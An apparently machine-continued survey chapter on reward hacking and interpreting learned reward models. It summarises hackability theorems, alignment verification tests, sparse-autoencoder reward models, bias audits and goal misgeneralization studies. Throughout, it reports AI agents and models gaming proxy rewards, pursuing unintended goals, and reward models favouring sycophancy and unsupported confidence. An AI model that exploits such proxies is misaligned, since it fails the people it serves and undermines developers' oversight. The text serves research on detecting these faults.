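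"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner values more. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans each room or doesn't. It gives no reward for the kitchen, but it never scores one choice above another that the owner values more.

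That changes if the robot can act at random. Compare cleaning the kitchen with tossing a coin and cleaning the attic only on heads. The owner values these at 1 and 0.5, but the proxy gives them 0 and 0.5, so it ranks them in the opposite order.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that hackability is nearly unavoidable. If a set of policies contains some policy together with all slight variations of it, two reward functions can be unhackable on that set only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. Together with the results behind STARC, this means that a useful unhackable proxy can differ from the true reward function only by shaping, rescaling or changes that leave expected rewards the same.

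The theorem's condition is so strict because a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state. Each weight is how often the policy takes that action there, with later occasions counting for less. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are these weights, and each reward function to an arrow pointing in the direction that increases return. If two arrows point in different directions, some small step raises the return under one reward function and lowers it under the other. A set of policies with room for small steps in every direction therefore contains two policies that the reward functions rank in opposite orders.

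As with imperfect world models, excluding bad policies doesn't help, because slight variations of nearly optimal policies are also nearly optimal. Allowing only policies that are almost free of randomness fails for the same reason. With a finite list of policies, however, a proxy can exist that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original proof, that the policies must not all lie on one line in the picture above. On a line, a reward function can only rank the policies in one direction, in the other, or all equally. The same paper shows that restricting policies to a finite list doesn't solve the problem for errors in world models.

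Skalse, Howe and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using these rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating the policy before deployment. They also admit that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only policies it underrates are ones that no training process would find. For example, they consider it very unlikely that an agent learning to wash dishes would also solve climate change.

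Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the definition too restrictive. In their version, a reasonable proxy is one whose rewards correlate with the true rewards when an agent follows some reference policy, such as the one it had before optimisation. Hacking occurs if maximising the proxy then gives a lower true return than the reference policy. An imperfect function can meet this standard. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the functions its method produces are not hackable in this sense. But the standard only requires an agent to do no worse than the reference policy, so an agent can meet it and still fall far short of what people want.

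### A driving test for robots

A designer may be able to check whether a robot will behave well by asking it a few well-chosen questions instead of comparing whole reward functions. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) try to build such a test. They count a robot as aligned if every policy that is optimal for the robot's reward function is also optimal for the human's. The reward functions that meet this condition form the *aligned reward set*.

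It isn't enough for the human's best policy to also be optimal for the robot's function. A function that gives 0 for everything makes every policy optimal, so a robot with that function might do anything.

The test is short if both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. For each state, let $\Phi^{(s,a)}$ be the expected discounted total of each feature if the robot takes action *a* and then follows the human's best policy. If *a* is a best action for the human and *b* is not, the robot's weights *w′* should satisfy

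$$w' \cdot \big(\Phi^{(s,a)} - \Phi^{(s,b)}\big) > 0.$$

A robot that meets this condition for every state and every such pair of actions is certain to be aligned. Many of the conditions follow from others, so the tester can delete the redundant ones and use the remaining short list to test any robot.

One example from Brown and colleagues is a grid in which the human gives 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each land square and −50 for each water square. Suppose, ignoring discounts, that the best route to the goal crosses three land squares and a shortcut crosses one land square and one water square. The robot will prefer the best route only if twice its weight for land exceeds its weight for water. The human's weights meet this condition, since −2 is more than −50. A robot that gives −1 for land and −1.5 for water fails it and would take the shortcut. For the whole grid, they needed only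 two questions: whether the robot would rather reach the goal than wander over land, and whether it prefers land to water.

The tester can ask for the robot's reward weights, or work them out from its rewards in at most as many states as there are features. Asking which of two routes the robot prefers also works. In random grids, tests based on the weights or on preferences between routes made no mistakes. Tests based only on the robot's next action were at best nearly as accurate, and occasionally passed a misaligned robot. No finite number of questions about the next action can give certainty, because a robot that chooses at random between a right and a wrong action would pass a ten-question test about once in 1,000 attempts.

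Brown and colleagues also built tests for a driving simulator from a person's preferences between pairs of trajectories. With a simulated person, one test classified every reward function correctly using only six questions. In a pilot using the researchers' own preferences, accuracy peaked at 72%, on a set chosen so that guessing would score about 50%. The pilot's standard of correctness was also rough, because the researchers called a reward function aligned if the best trajectory for it looked reasonable.

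Their most surprising result is a test that covers infinitely many environments and doesn't require known features. Suppose the human's rewards are scaled from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, and some state scores 0.6. The tester builds an environment where the robot can either stay in that state forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with 55% probability and otherwise to the worst. A second environment offers the same choice, but with a 65% probability of reaching the best state. If the robot stays in the first environment and gambles in the second, its score for the state must lie between 0.55 and 0.65.

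The two environments offer such gambles in every state at once. If the robot answers them all correctly, each of its scores is within 0.05 of the human's. With a discount factor of 0.9, it can then lose at most 1 unit of return, out of a possible 10, in any environment with the same states, even if the actions and their effects are completely different.

### Applying the test to deep networks

The short test assumes that the human's reward weights are known, that the human and robot use the same features, and that the robot acts optimally for its reward function. Each of these assumptions may be false for a deep network.

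Brown and colleagues defend the assumption about features by pointing out that a network can learn arbitrarily complex features and combine them in a final linear layer. Many reward models have such a layer. If it takes 4,096 inputs, the model is a weighted sum of 4,096 features, and an engineer can read the weights from the file. But nobody knows what the human's weights on those features would be. Estimating them from human judgments would mean training a second reward model on the first one's features, and neither model could then reward anything those features leave out. Brown and colleagues mention methods that let a robot notice when its features can't explain what a person tells it and ask for new ones. They also argue that an approximate test is still useful, which seems right if people use it to find faults and don't treat a pass as proof.

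A tester can predict an agent's actions from its answers because the tester assumes the agent behaves optimally. A planner with a correct reward function but a faulty world model would answer every question about preferences correctly and still act badly. A trained policy with no utility module may not have a reward function to base its answers on, so its answers and its actions could come from different computations. This is also a problem for anyone who infers a language model's goals from its choices.

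The two-environment test also has practical problems. It requires knowing the robot's choice in every state, and a robot with a camera has far more possible states than anyone could list. The test environments must also contain the same states as the real ones. A robot that can tell a laboratory from a house is in a different state in each, so passing the test in the laboratory doesn't guarantee anything about the house.

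An agent with a utility module is easier to test than one without, because engineers can have the module score any two outcomes and compare its ranking with a person's. A wrong ranking proves that the module has a fault, but a faulty module can still rank many pairs correctly. The Mirage function, for example, would correctly rank any two outcomes that didn't involve the far side of the wall.

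## Interpreting learned reward models

Comparing rankings can miss faults, so researchers have also tried to work out how learned reward models compute their scores. A good explanation should let someone predict the score of a new input and help them predict what a policy trained on the scores will do. It should also reveal unsuspected faults. Several methods have predicted scores with some success, but few researchers have checked their explanations against a trained policy's behaviour.

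### Small networks in simple games

In 2020, Michaud and colleagues carried out what they believed was the first study to apply neural-network interpretability methods to reward functions. They trained small reward models on the true rewards of simple games, which should be easier to learn from than human judgments. They made *saliency maps*, which show how strongly each part of the input affects the output. For small images, they calculated how much the reward would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Single pixels matter little in Atari games, so for those they blurred one region at a time and recorded the change in reward.

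In one of the games, played on a small grid, a goal block appears in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for moving onto it. The reward model receives an image from before the move and another from after it. The game's own code uses both, because the agent hides the goal block when standing on it. But the saliency map showed that the reward model depended almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model had instead learned to give 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 otherwise.

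They checked this with images made by hand. When they removed the goal block, the model gave a reward of nearly 1, although there was no goal for the agent to reach. When they put a block in each corner and the agent on one of them, the model gave nearly 0 instead of 1. With many blocks on the grid, it gave a large negative reward.

The explanation correctly predicted the direction of the errors on inputs unlike any in the training data, but it was a poor guide to behaviour. In a version of the game with a goal in both corners, policies trained on the faulty reward earned almost as much true reward as policies trained on the correct one. The faulty reward was slightly negative while both goal blocks were visible and rose to about 0 when the agent covered one, so the agent still did best by going to a goal.

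The fault could be disastrous in a different environment. Michaud and colleagues imagine adding an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. An agent with the faulty reward would head for that object and earn no true reward. A saliency map can't distinguish this case from the harmless one because it treats all changes in reward alike, whether or not they affect what the agent does. A tiny change that swaps the rewards of the best and second-best states can send the agent somewhere else, while rescaling every reward has no effect on the best policy.

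Saliency maps revealed a fault that surprised the researchers. In the game Seaquest, the reward model responded mostly to the score display. The display changes as soon as the player earns a point, so the model could detect rewards from a change in those pixels without modeling the game or even reading the digits. In Breakout, where the display updates one step late, the model tracked the ball instead.

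When Michaud and colleagues removed the display from Seaquest, the model's rewards became much noisier. A policy trained on them still earned 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display in place, the figures were 712 and 1,746. The reward model did depend on the display, but these scores show little clear harm from that dependence. Michaud and colleagues also warn that their methods might give engineers a false sense of security, because a map may fail to reveal a problem.

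### Removing harmless complexity

Some of what makes a reward function hard to read has no effect on which policies are best. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, try to strip it away before anyone looks at the rewards. They use potential shaping in reverse, searching for the potentials Φ that make the rewards as small as possible on average:

$$\min_\Phi \; \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\,\big|.$$

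This tends to leave most rewards near zero, so a reader can concentrate on the few that aren't. A second version makes successive rewards as similar as possible, and the result is easier to read when the reward changes gradually along a path.

On a ten-by-ten grid, Jenner and Gleave took a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and added several kinds of shaping to it, including random potentials. Their method recovered a reward close to the original each time. But when they applied it to rewards learned from simulated preferences or demonstrations, the simplified versions were still noisy and hard to understand.

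If no choice of potentials removes the noise, the learned reward differs from the true one by more than shaping, and the noise left in the plot probably reflects real errors. Such an error could change the best policy in some environment, though the plot doesn't show which environment. The simplified reward may also mislead people about what training will produce, because shaping can make a good policy easier or harder to find.

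Jenner and Gleave could plot the reward of every possible move in a small grid, so any suspicious value was visible. In a task with continuous movement, they plotted rewards only along an expert's paths. Such a plot would have missed the Mirage function's false reward on the far side of the wall.

### Explaining by comparison

People often explain a judgment by describing what would have changed it. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) applies this to learned reward functions by comparing a trajectory with an alternative that earns a different reward. If a car earns 4 for driving straight ahead but would have earned 2 for swerving towards the next lane, someone who sees both trajectories and their rewards can guess that the function penalises swerving.

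A search algorithm looks for alternative trajectories that start from the same state as the original and stay similar to it but receive a very different reward. It also favours trajectories that are short, realistic and unlike those in earlier explanations.

Wehner and colleagues tried this on a reward function learned from 1,000 demonstrations in a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. In place of a human reader, a neural network was trained on 800 explanations to predict the average reward of new trajectories. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the real rewards, although it learned much less from randomly generated comparisons.

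The explanations therefore carried some information about new inputs but left out a good deal. Nobody knows how much a person would learn from them. The network's input for each trajectory was limited to 46 quantities chosen by the researchers, such as the time spent using an item or the average distance from an object. If the reward function had depended on something outside that list, the only sign would have been poor predictions. The test also covered only rewards, so it gives no evidence that a reader could predict what a policy would do.

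### Sparse autoencoders

Reward models for chatbots are far larger. Developers usually make one by taking a trained language model and replacing its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number. As the network processes an answer, each layer produces a vector of several thousand numbers called *activations*. Most of these numbers have no readable meaning on their own because each one helps represent many different things.

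A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites these activations in a form people may be able to read. If *x* is a vector of activations, a common version computes

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

The vector *z* is much longer than *x*, but TopK keeps only its *K* largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the vector *b* to make the reconstruction $\hat x$ as close to *x* as possible. Each entry of *z* is a *feature*. Since only a few features can be active at once, the autoencoder reconstructs *x* best if each one captures a pattern that occurs often. To find out what a feature represents, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and ask a person or a language model what those texts have in common.

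Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build an autoencoder into the reward model itself. They call the result SARM. The largest version consists of the lower half of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, followed by an autoencoder with about 65,000 features. At most 192 of these are active for any answer, and the reward is their weighted sum:

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

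Zhang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on ordinary web text. They then froze it and trained the weights *w*, together with the layers of the language model below the autoencoder, on about 80,000 human comparisons. Finally, GPT-4o described the features. A feature it associated with harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.00088, and one for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080.

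Anyone can now list the exact contributions that make up a score. Predicting the score of a new answer also requires accurate feature descriptions, and some published examples raise doubts about these. The feature described as "ethical considerations", which raises the reward, also responds to a stock closing line inviting more questions. The one for derogatory and offensive content responds to a mild joke about tourists in a bar. If a reward model gave extra points for a polite ending, an auditor relying on the ethics label would miss it.

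SARM's readable structure doesn't seem to have made it inaccurate. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of whether a reward model ranks good answers above bad ones, it scored 73.6. Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model with nearly twice as many parameters, scored 71.8. When Zhang and colleagues replaced SARM's trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, its score fell to 68.4, so the trained features were useful. However, they didn't train an ordinary reward model of the same size on the same data, which would have shown how the readable structure affects accuracy.

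The autoencoder's position matters more. In a smaller version of SARM, the score was 36.2 with the autoencoder a quarter of the way up the language model, 62.5 with it halfway up, and 62.9 with it at the top.

Zhang and colleagues also edited the objective directly. They found the feature most closely associated with safety and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for safe answers to safety questions rose, while other scores hardly changed. Edits like this make a separate utility module attractive. They did not test how a language model trained on the edited scores would behave.

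### Testing features through the training data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, attach an autoencoder to an existing reward model without changing how it computes rewards. They wanted to find features related to safety, so they compared how active each feature was in preferred and rejected answers. For feature *i*, with total activations $h_i^+$ in the preferred answers and $h_i^-$ in the rejected ones, they computed

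$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}.$$

The constant *C* stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. Shi and colleagues then had GPT-4o rate the safety relevance of the features with the largest positive or negative scores, and kept the 32 with the top rating. In a check on 500 random features, people and GPT-4o gave identical ratings more than 80% of the time.

To test the features, the researchers used them to estimate how strongly each of about 102,000 training comparisons taught the reward model to favour safe answers. They then swapped the labels on the comparisons with the highest estimates, marking the worse answer as preferred, and trained a new reward model. The table gives results for the smaller of their two models, with a billion parameters. Scores are percentages on the safety and chat parts of an earlier version of RewardBench.

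| Labels swapped | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 0.5%, chosen using the features | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| 5%, chosen using the features | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| 5%, chosen using the reward model's own scores | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 5%, chosen at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |

Swapping about 500 labels lowered the model's safety score by nine points, with almost no effect on chat. The features also helped to clean the data. Removing the 4% of comparisons with the lowest estimates raised the safety score to 94.2, and a larger model's score from 94.9 to 96.5.

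This is stronger evidence than a plausible description because it links the features to a measurable effect. But the effect comes from changing the training data. Swapping a label reverses the preference between two whole answers, which may also differ in ways the 32 features don't capture. The experiment shows that the features are useful for picking out comparisons that matter for safety, but not that the reward model calculates its scores from them. Shi and colleagues didn't train a language model on the altered rewards.

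Even their main example, the top-ranked feature, has a puzzling description. GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful material, which suggests it would be more active in rejected answers, but its score of +0.59 means it is more active in preferred ones. Perhaps safe answers activate it by naming the harm they decline to help with.

SAFER is also poorly suited to finding unsuspected faults, because its rating step deliberately discards features that separate preferred from rejected answers but are unrelated to safety. An auditor looking for strange influences on the reward would want to start with those features.

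### Doubts about readable features

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models to see whether readable features are also useful. To measure readability, they had a language model describe a feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. To measure usefulness, they amplified a feature while the language model was writing and checked whether the text moved towards the intended concept without becoming incoherent.

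The rank correlation between an autoencoder's readability and its usefulness for controlling text was 0.298. In a pair of autoencoders, the more readable one was also better for controlling text about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When Wang and colleagues looked only at the features that most changed the language model's predictions, the correlation disappeared. They studied ordinary language models, so the result may not carry over to SARM, whose features feed directly into the score. Still, it suggests that a clear description of a feature is weak evidence that editing the feature will have the described effect.

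A feature can also track something simpler than its description suggests. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on a language model's activations for 1,000 pieces of reasoning that had earned a high reward in reinforcement learning and 1,000 that had earned a low one. A small set of features separated the two groups neatly, and could easily have been labelled features of good reasoning.

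Nagilla and colleagues then tried to separate the groups without the autoencoder. Given one text from each group, a classifier using only word and phrase frequencies identified the high-reward text 75 to 83% of the time. Another classifier reached 70% using only the length, whether the reasoning section had an end marker, and whether the final answer was in a box. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward texts and 69% of the others. The autoencoder's features had mostly captured whether the solution was complete.

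The study was small, with a single run of each experiment. Still, its checks require few resources, and researchers could apply them to any feature that supposedly represents honesty, safety or good reasoning.

### Looking for known biases

Auditors can learn a lot about a reward model without examining the network's internals, by changing one property of an answer and seeing whether and how its score changes. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, March 2026) examined five reward models this way. Four were recent models at or near the top of the rankings, and the fifth was older.

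One test of length bias used school mathematics problems, each with a generated correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded correct answer of about 480 words. A model that rewards correctness regardless of length should score each correct answer above the wrong one equally often. The older model favoured padding, while several of the newer ones favoured brevity and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and had evidently overcorrected.

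Another test by Fein and colleagues measured agreement with the user. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message and checked whether the model now favoured an answer that agreed with that suggestion.

| Bias | What the audit found | Effect of a simple correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Older model favours long answers; several newer ones penalise them | Reduced the bias |
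| Hedging | Accuracy falls by 22.6% on average if the correct answer begins with an expression of doubt | Reduced the bias |
| Position | Results vary by 2 to 28% with the place of the correct answer in a list | Reduced the bias in three models |
| Agreement | Models favour the user's wrong suggestion in 24 to 63% of cases | Also reduced agreement with users who were right |
| Writing style | Scores vary with how typical the text is of particular language models | Classed as resistant to correction |

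The correction relies on the idea that a bias may correspond to a single direction in the space of activations. For hedging, Fein and colleagues took pairs of answers that were identical except that one began by expressing doubt. They averaged the last-layer activations of each group, subtracted one average from the other, and rescaled the result to a direction *p* of length 1. They then removed that direction from the activations *h* of every new answer:

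$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

If the last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum $w \cdot h$, the new reward is

$$w \cdot h' = \big(w - (w \cdot p)\,p\big) \cdot h.$$

An engineer could therefore make the same correction permanently by editing the weights of the last layer, without retraining anything.

Combining the length, hedging and position corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. A related correction for stated confidence had mixed results. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between how strongly each reward model favoured labels such as "confidence: high" and whether it could answer the question. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. In the second model, the preference for confidence was partly justified, and the correction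 removed useful information along with the bias.

The length correction also worked in a test closer to real use, in which a language model wrote 64 answers to each new mathematics problem and the reward model picked one. The correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.076 to 0.007, so the direction predicted scores well beyond the examples used to define it. However, the share of correct picks rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. As with the faulty gridworld reward, a clear fault in the scores made little difference to the outcome on that task. Fein and colleagues didn't examine what happens when a language model trains against these biases for many steps, which would give it more opportunity to exploit them.

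Researchers designed each of these tests to check for something they already suspected. The dependence on position and writing style was a new finding for reward models, but they found it because they were looking for it.

### Trying every one-word answer

When answers are very short, researchers can test all of them. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (January 2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues used ten leading reward models to score every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary as the answer to a question. Some of the reward models were based on Google's Gemma language models and others on Meta's Llama.

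Earlier work with this method used two reward models to score answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained both on the same human comparisons, but one was based on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues found this pattern across 54 variations of such questions, using words that psychologists had sorted into categories. Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and words about relationships lower, than Gemma-based models did. When the question asked for the *worst* thing, the pattern reversed. The difference was moderate. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models averaged five words about relationships and none about achievement, while the Llama-based models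 averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

To trace the difference to its source, the researchers compared the language models themselves. If Gemma gives a word the probability *p* and Llama gives it *q*, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama by fine-tuning is log *q* − log *p*, up to a constant. The trouble is that words neither model would ever say can have enormous ratios. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted the difference by the average probability:

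$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

If *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.5, their mean is 0.3 and their logarithms differ by 1.61, so the score is 0.3 × 1.61, or 0.48. If the probabilities are one in a billion and one in a million, their logarithms differ by 6.9, but the score is only about 0.000003. "Freedom" had a higher score than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model.

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from one small Gemma and one small Llama, using identical data and settings. Training used about 77,000 comparisons, and the gap between the two models' values narrowed only during the first third. With a different dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Other researchers had trained a Gemma and Llama pair on more than 630,000 comparisons,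 using a method that preserves more of the original language model, and that pair also had a striking gap.

The comparisons used to train a reward model rarely bear on whether love matters more than freedom, so its ranking of the two probably comes from the language model it started from. Reward models that start from the same language model may therefore agree because they share its biases, which makes them a weaker check on each other.

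Exhaustive scoring can reveal a fault that nobody suspected, because it ranks every possible answer, including those nobody thought to test. It also shows which answer a best-of-N system would choose if it could draft every possible one. Scoring every answer becomes impractical as answers get longer. A vocabulary of 100,000 entries allows ten billion two-word answers, so for longer ones researchers have to search for high scores without checking everything. In the earlier work, such searches found similar patterns in answers of up to nine words or fragments. Christian and colleagues expect these preferences to affect language models trained on the rewards, but their evidence comes from the reward models' scores.

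### Explanations in words

RewardExplainer, which He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, introduced in September, tries to describe a reward model's reasons in ordinary language. It is a language model that receives two answers, along with the information about which one scored higher, and writes down behaviours that might account for the difference. Its training works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes explanations for many pairs of answers, and the explainer learns to imitate them.
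2. The explainer proposes several explanations for each new pair, such as "uses a friendlier tone".
3. Another language model adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
4. The reward model scores the rewritten answers. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour raised the score and removing it lowered the score.
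5. Further training makes the explainer more likely to write explanations that pass.

He and colleagues tested the explainer on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. Depending on the reward model and the explainer's size, 38 to 48% of its explanations passed both tests, compared with 35 to 38% of GPT-4o's own explanations and 19 to 23% of those from an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. If the rewrites moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of the explanations would pass.

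More than half of the explanations therefore failed to predict how the score would respond to a change. The rewriting may have caused some of these failures, since it is hard to make an answer friendlier without changing anything else. The paper also reports that 82 to 92% of the time, the explanations correctly predicted which answer the reward model had preferred. But the explainer already had that information, so an explanation could do well on this measure by describing a distinctive feature of the preferred answer, even one that didn't affect the reward model's score.

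Because it has no fixed list of attributes, RewardExplainer can in principle name a bias that nobody had considered. From only 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues drew up six suspects:

- padding that adds no substance
- polished, expert-sounding wording
- repeating the user's own details back to them
- mentioning applications that nobody asked about
- assertive phrasing
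- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

The last complements Fein and colleagues' finding that other reward models penalize hedging. An answer that begins "I'm not entirely sure" may lose points, while one that claims "80–90% confidence" may gain them, even if nothing supports the figure.

To correct the biases, He and colleagues added the favoured features to the rejected answers in ordinary training comparisons, so that the reward model would learn to prefer the better answer despite those features. On a test of susceptibility to reward hacking, RM-Mistral-7B improved from 70.2 to 78.7. Most of that gain came from having more data, since the same amount of ordinary comparisons raised the score to 76.2. The targeted data made a clearer difference on a separate test of bias, where it raised the score from 69.0 to 74.5, compared with 70.1 for ordinary data. General accuracy fell slightly,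 from 63.5 to 62.2. Training against one bias can also produce the opposite one, as with the newer reward models that penalise length.

All six suspected flaws resemble known ones, and the method makes this likely. Some of the explainer's training data came from collections of known reward hacks, and a language model helped separate explanations that described a bias from those that described real quality. This step would miss any flaw that the language model misclassified as quality, and it might also miss flaws that the language model shares with the reward model.

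## Locating goals in networks without a utility module

A reward model's output is known to be a reward, whereas a trained policy outputs only actions. Even if the policy persistently pursues something, no part of it is labelled as a goal. Its training reward is an unreliable guide to what it pursues because, as Turner pointed out, training also reinforces whatever always accompanies the reward.

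### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the agents often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. They still cleared the obstacles, so they had kept their skills. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though its training reward was correct.

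Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why ordinary training allows this. In one of their games, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training levels, and the return for each level lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner then averages at most 0.01 less than the best possible mouse. If training can stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best average return, it can produce this mouse. In levels where the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse may miss almost all of the available return.

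Their remedy is to train for the worst case. While the agent learns, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret (the return it loses compared with the best policy) is highest. A corner-seeking mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner, so the adversary picks levels with the cheese elsewhere, and the mouse has to learn to look for it. The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret on every level. In theory, if training gets within ε of zero worst-case regret, the agent loses at most ε on any level, however rare that level was in training.

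Real adversaries are weaker. With ordinary training, the mice stopped heading for the corner only when the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. The regret-based methods all worked when such levels made up 1% of the total, and some worked below that. They failed when the levels were even rarer, because the adversaries could only replay levels they had come across or make small edits to them. In a harder game with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. It estimated the best possible return on a level from the agent's best return there so far, and the agent had rarely done well on the levels that mattered.

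The method also needs a reward function that is correct in the unusual levels. It makes a wrong goal less likely but does not show which goal an agent has.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers usually train an agent in several stages with different rewards, so its goals may depend on more than the last stage. In May 2026, Brown and Young studied this in small mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to reach one object, such as a red cross, and then in most cases trained it further to reach a second object. They did this for 108 combinations. They then tested each finished agent on every pair from 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

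The agents' choices between two objects were fairly coherent, even though nothing in training had told them how to choose. Brown and Young gave each object a score and predicted choices from the difference between two scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's favourite in about 90% of the rest.

The agents generalised more by shape than by colour, and goals from the first stage persisted after the second. To explain this, Brown and Young model an agent's values with only ten numbers, one for each colour or shape. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises those features until the goal's value reaches some target level *v*. In the simplest case, where all features are equally easy to learn, the update is

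$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{v - \phi\cdot w}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi,$$

where *w* holds the feature values and φ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for the others. Suppose *v* is 4, all values start at 0, and the agent trains first on a red cross and then on a black cross.

| Feature | Value after the red cross | Value after the black cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 |
| Cross | 2 | 3 |
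| Black | 0 | 1 |

When the second stage starts, the black cross is already worth 2 because it is a cross. Training adds the missing 2 by raising the value of each of its features by 1. The finished agent values the black cross at 4 and the red cross at 5, so it would choose the red cross about 73% of the time, even though it trained on the black one last. If the stages had come in the other order, it would favour the black cross. In the real agents too, a feature that appeared in both goals became more valuable, and the new feature in the second goal gained less than it would have otherwise.

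The full model also allows for agents learning some features faster than others and confusing features with each other. It has 57 fitted constants and covers 298 agents, including some that trained with distracting objects present. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well on the whole dataset, so order has only a modest effect. All the agents used the same type of network, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once.

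This is a theory of how training history shapes choices. Ten numbers can summarise an agent's choices even if the network doesn't store them anywhere.

### Plans in a Sokoban player

An agent that always runs right may be trying to reach the right-hand wall, or it may have a habit of running right. An internal plan would be better evidence of a goal, because a plan connects the next action to a later outcome. Researchers have looked for plans in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

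Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent with no separate world model or planner. Its network has three layers, which run three times before each move. Every layer keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two facts about a square from its 32 numbers:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does
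- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does

The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network had already computed much of what the agent was going to do. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes changed as the network ran. For example, the agent would replace an obvious but blocked route with a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent was using the time to improve its plan.

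They then tried to change the plan. To make the network represent a square as, say, "the agent will enter from above", they added the probe's direction for that answer, $w_k$, to the square's activations *g*:

$$g' = g + w_k.$$

Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They marked squares on the short route as "never" and marked the start of the long route with the appropriate direction. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares vectors from trained probes with random vectors of similar size.

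| Layer edited | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random | Box's path: trained probe | Box's path: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |
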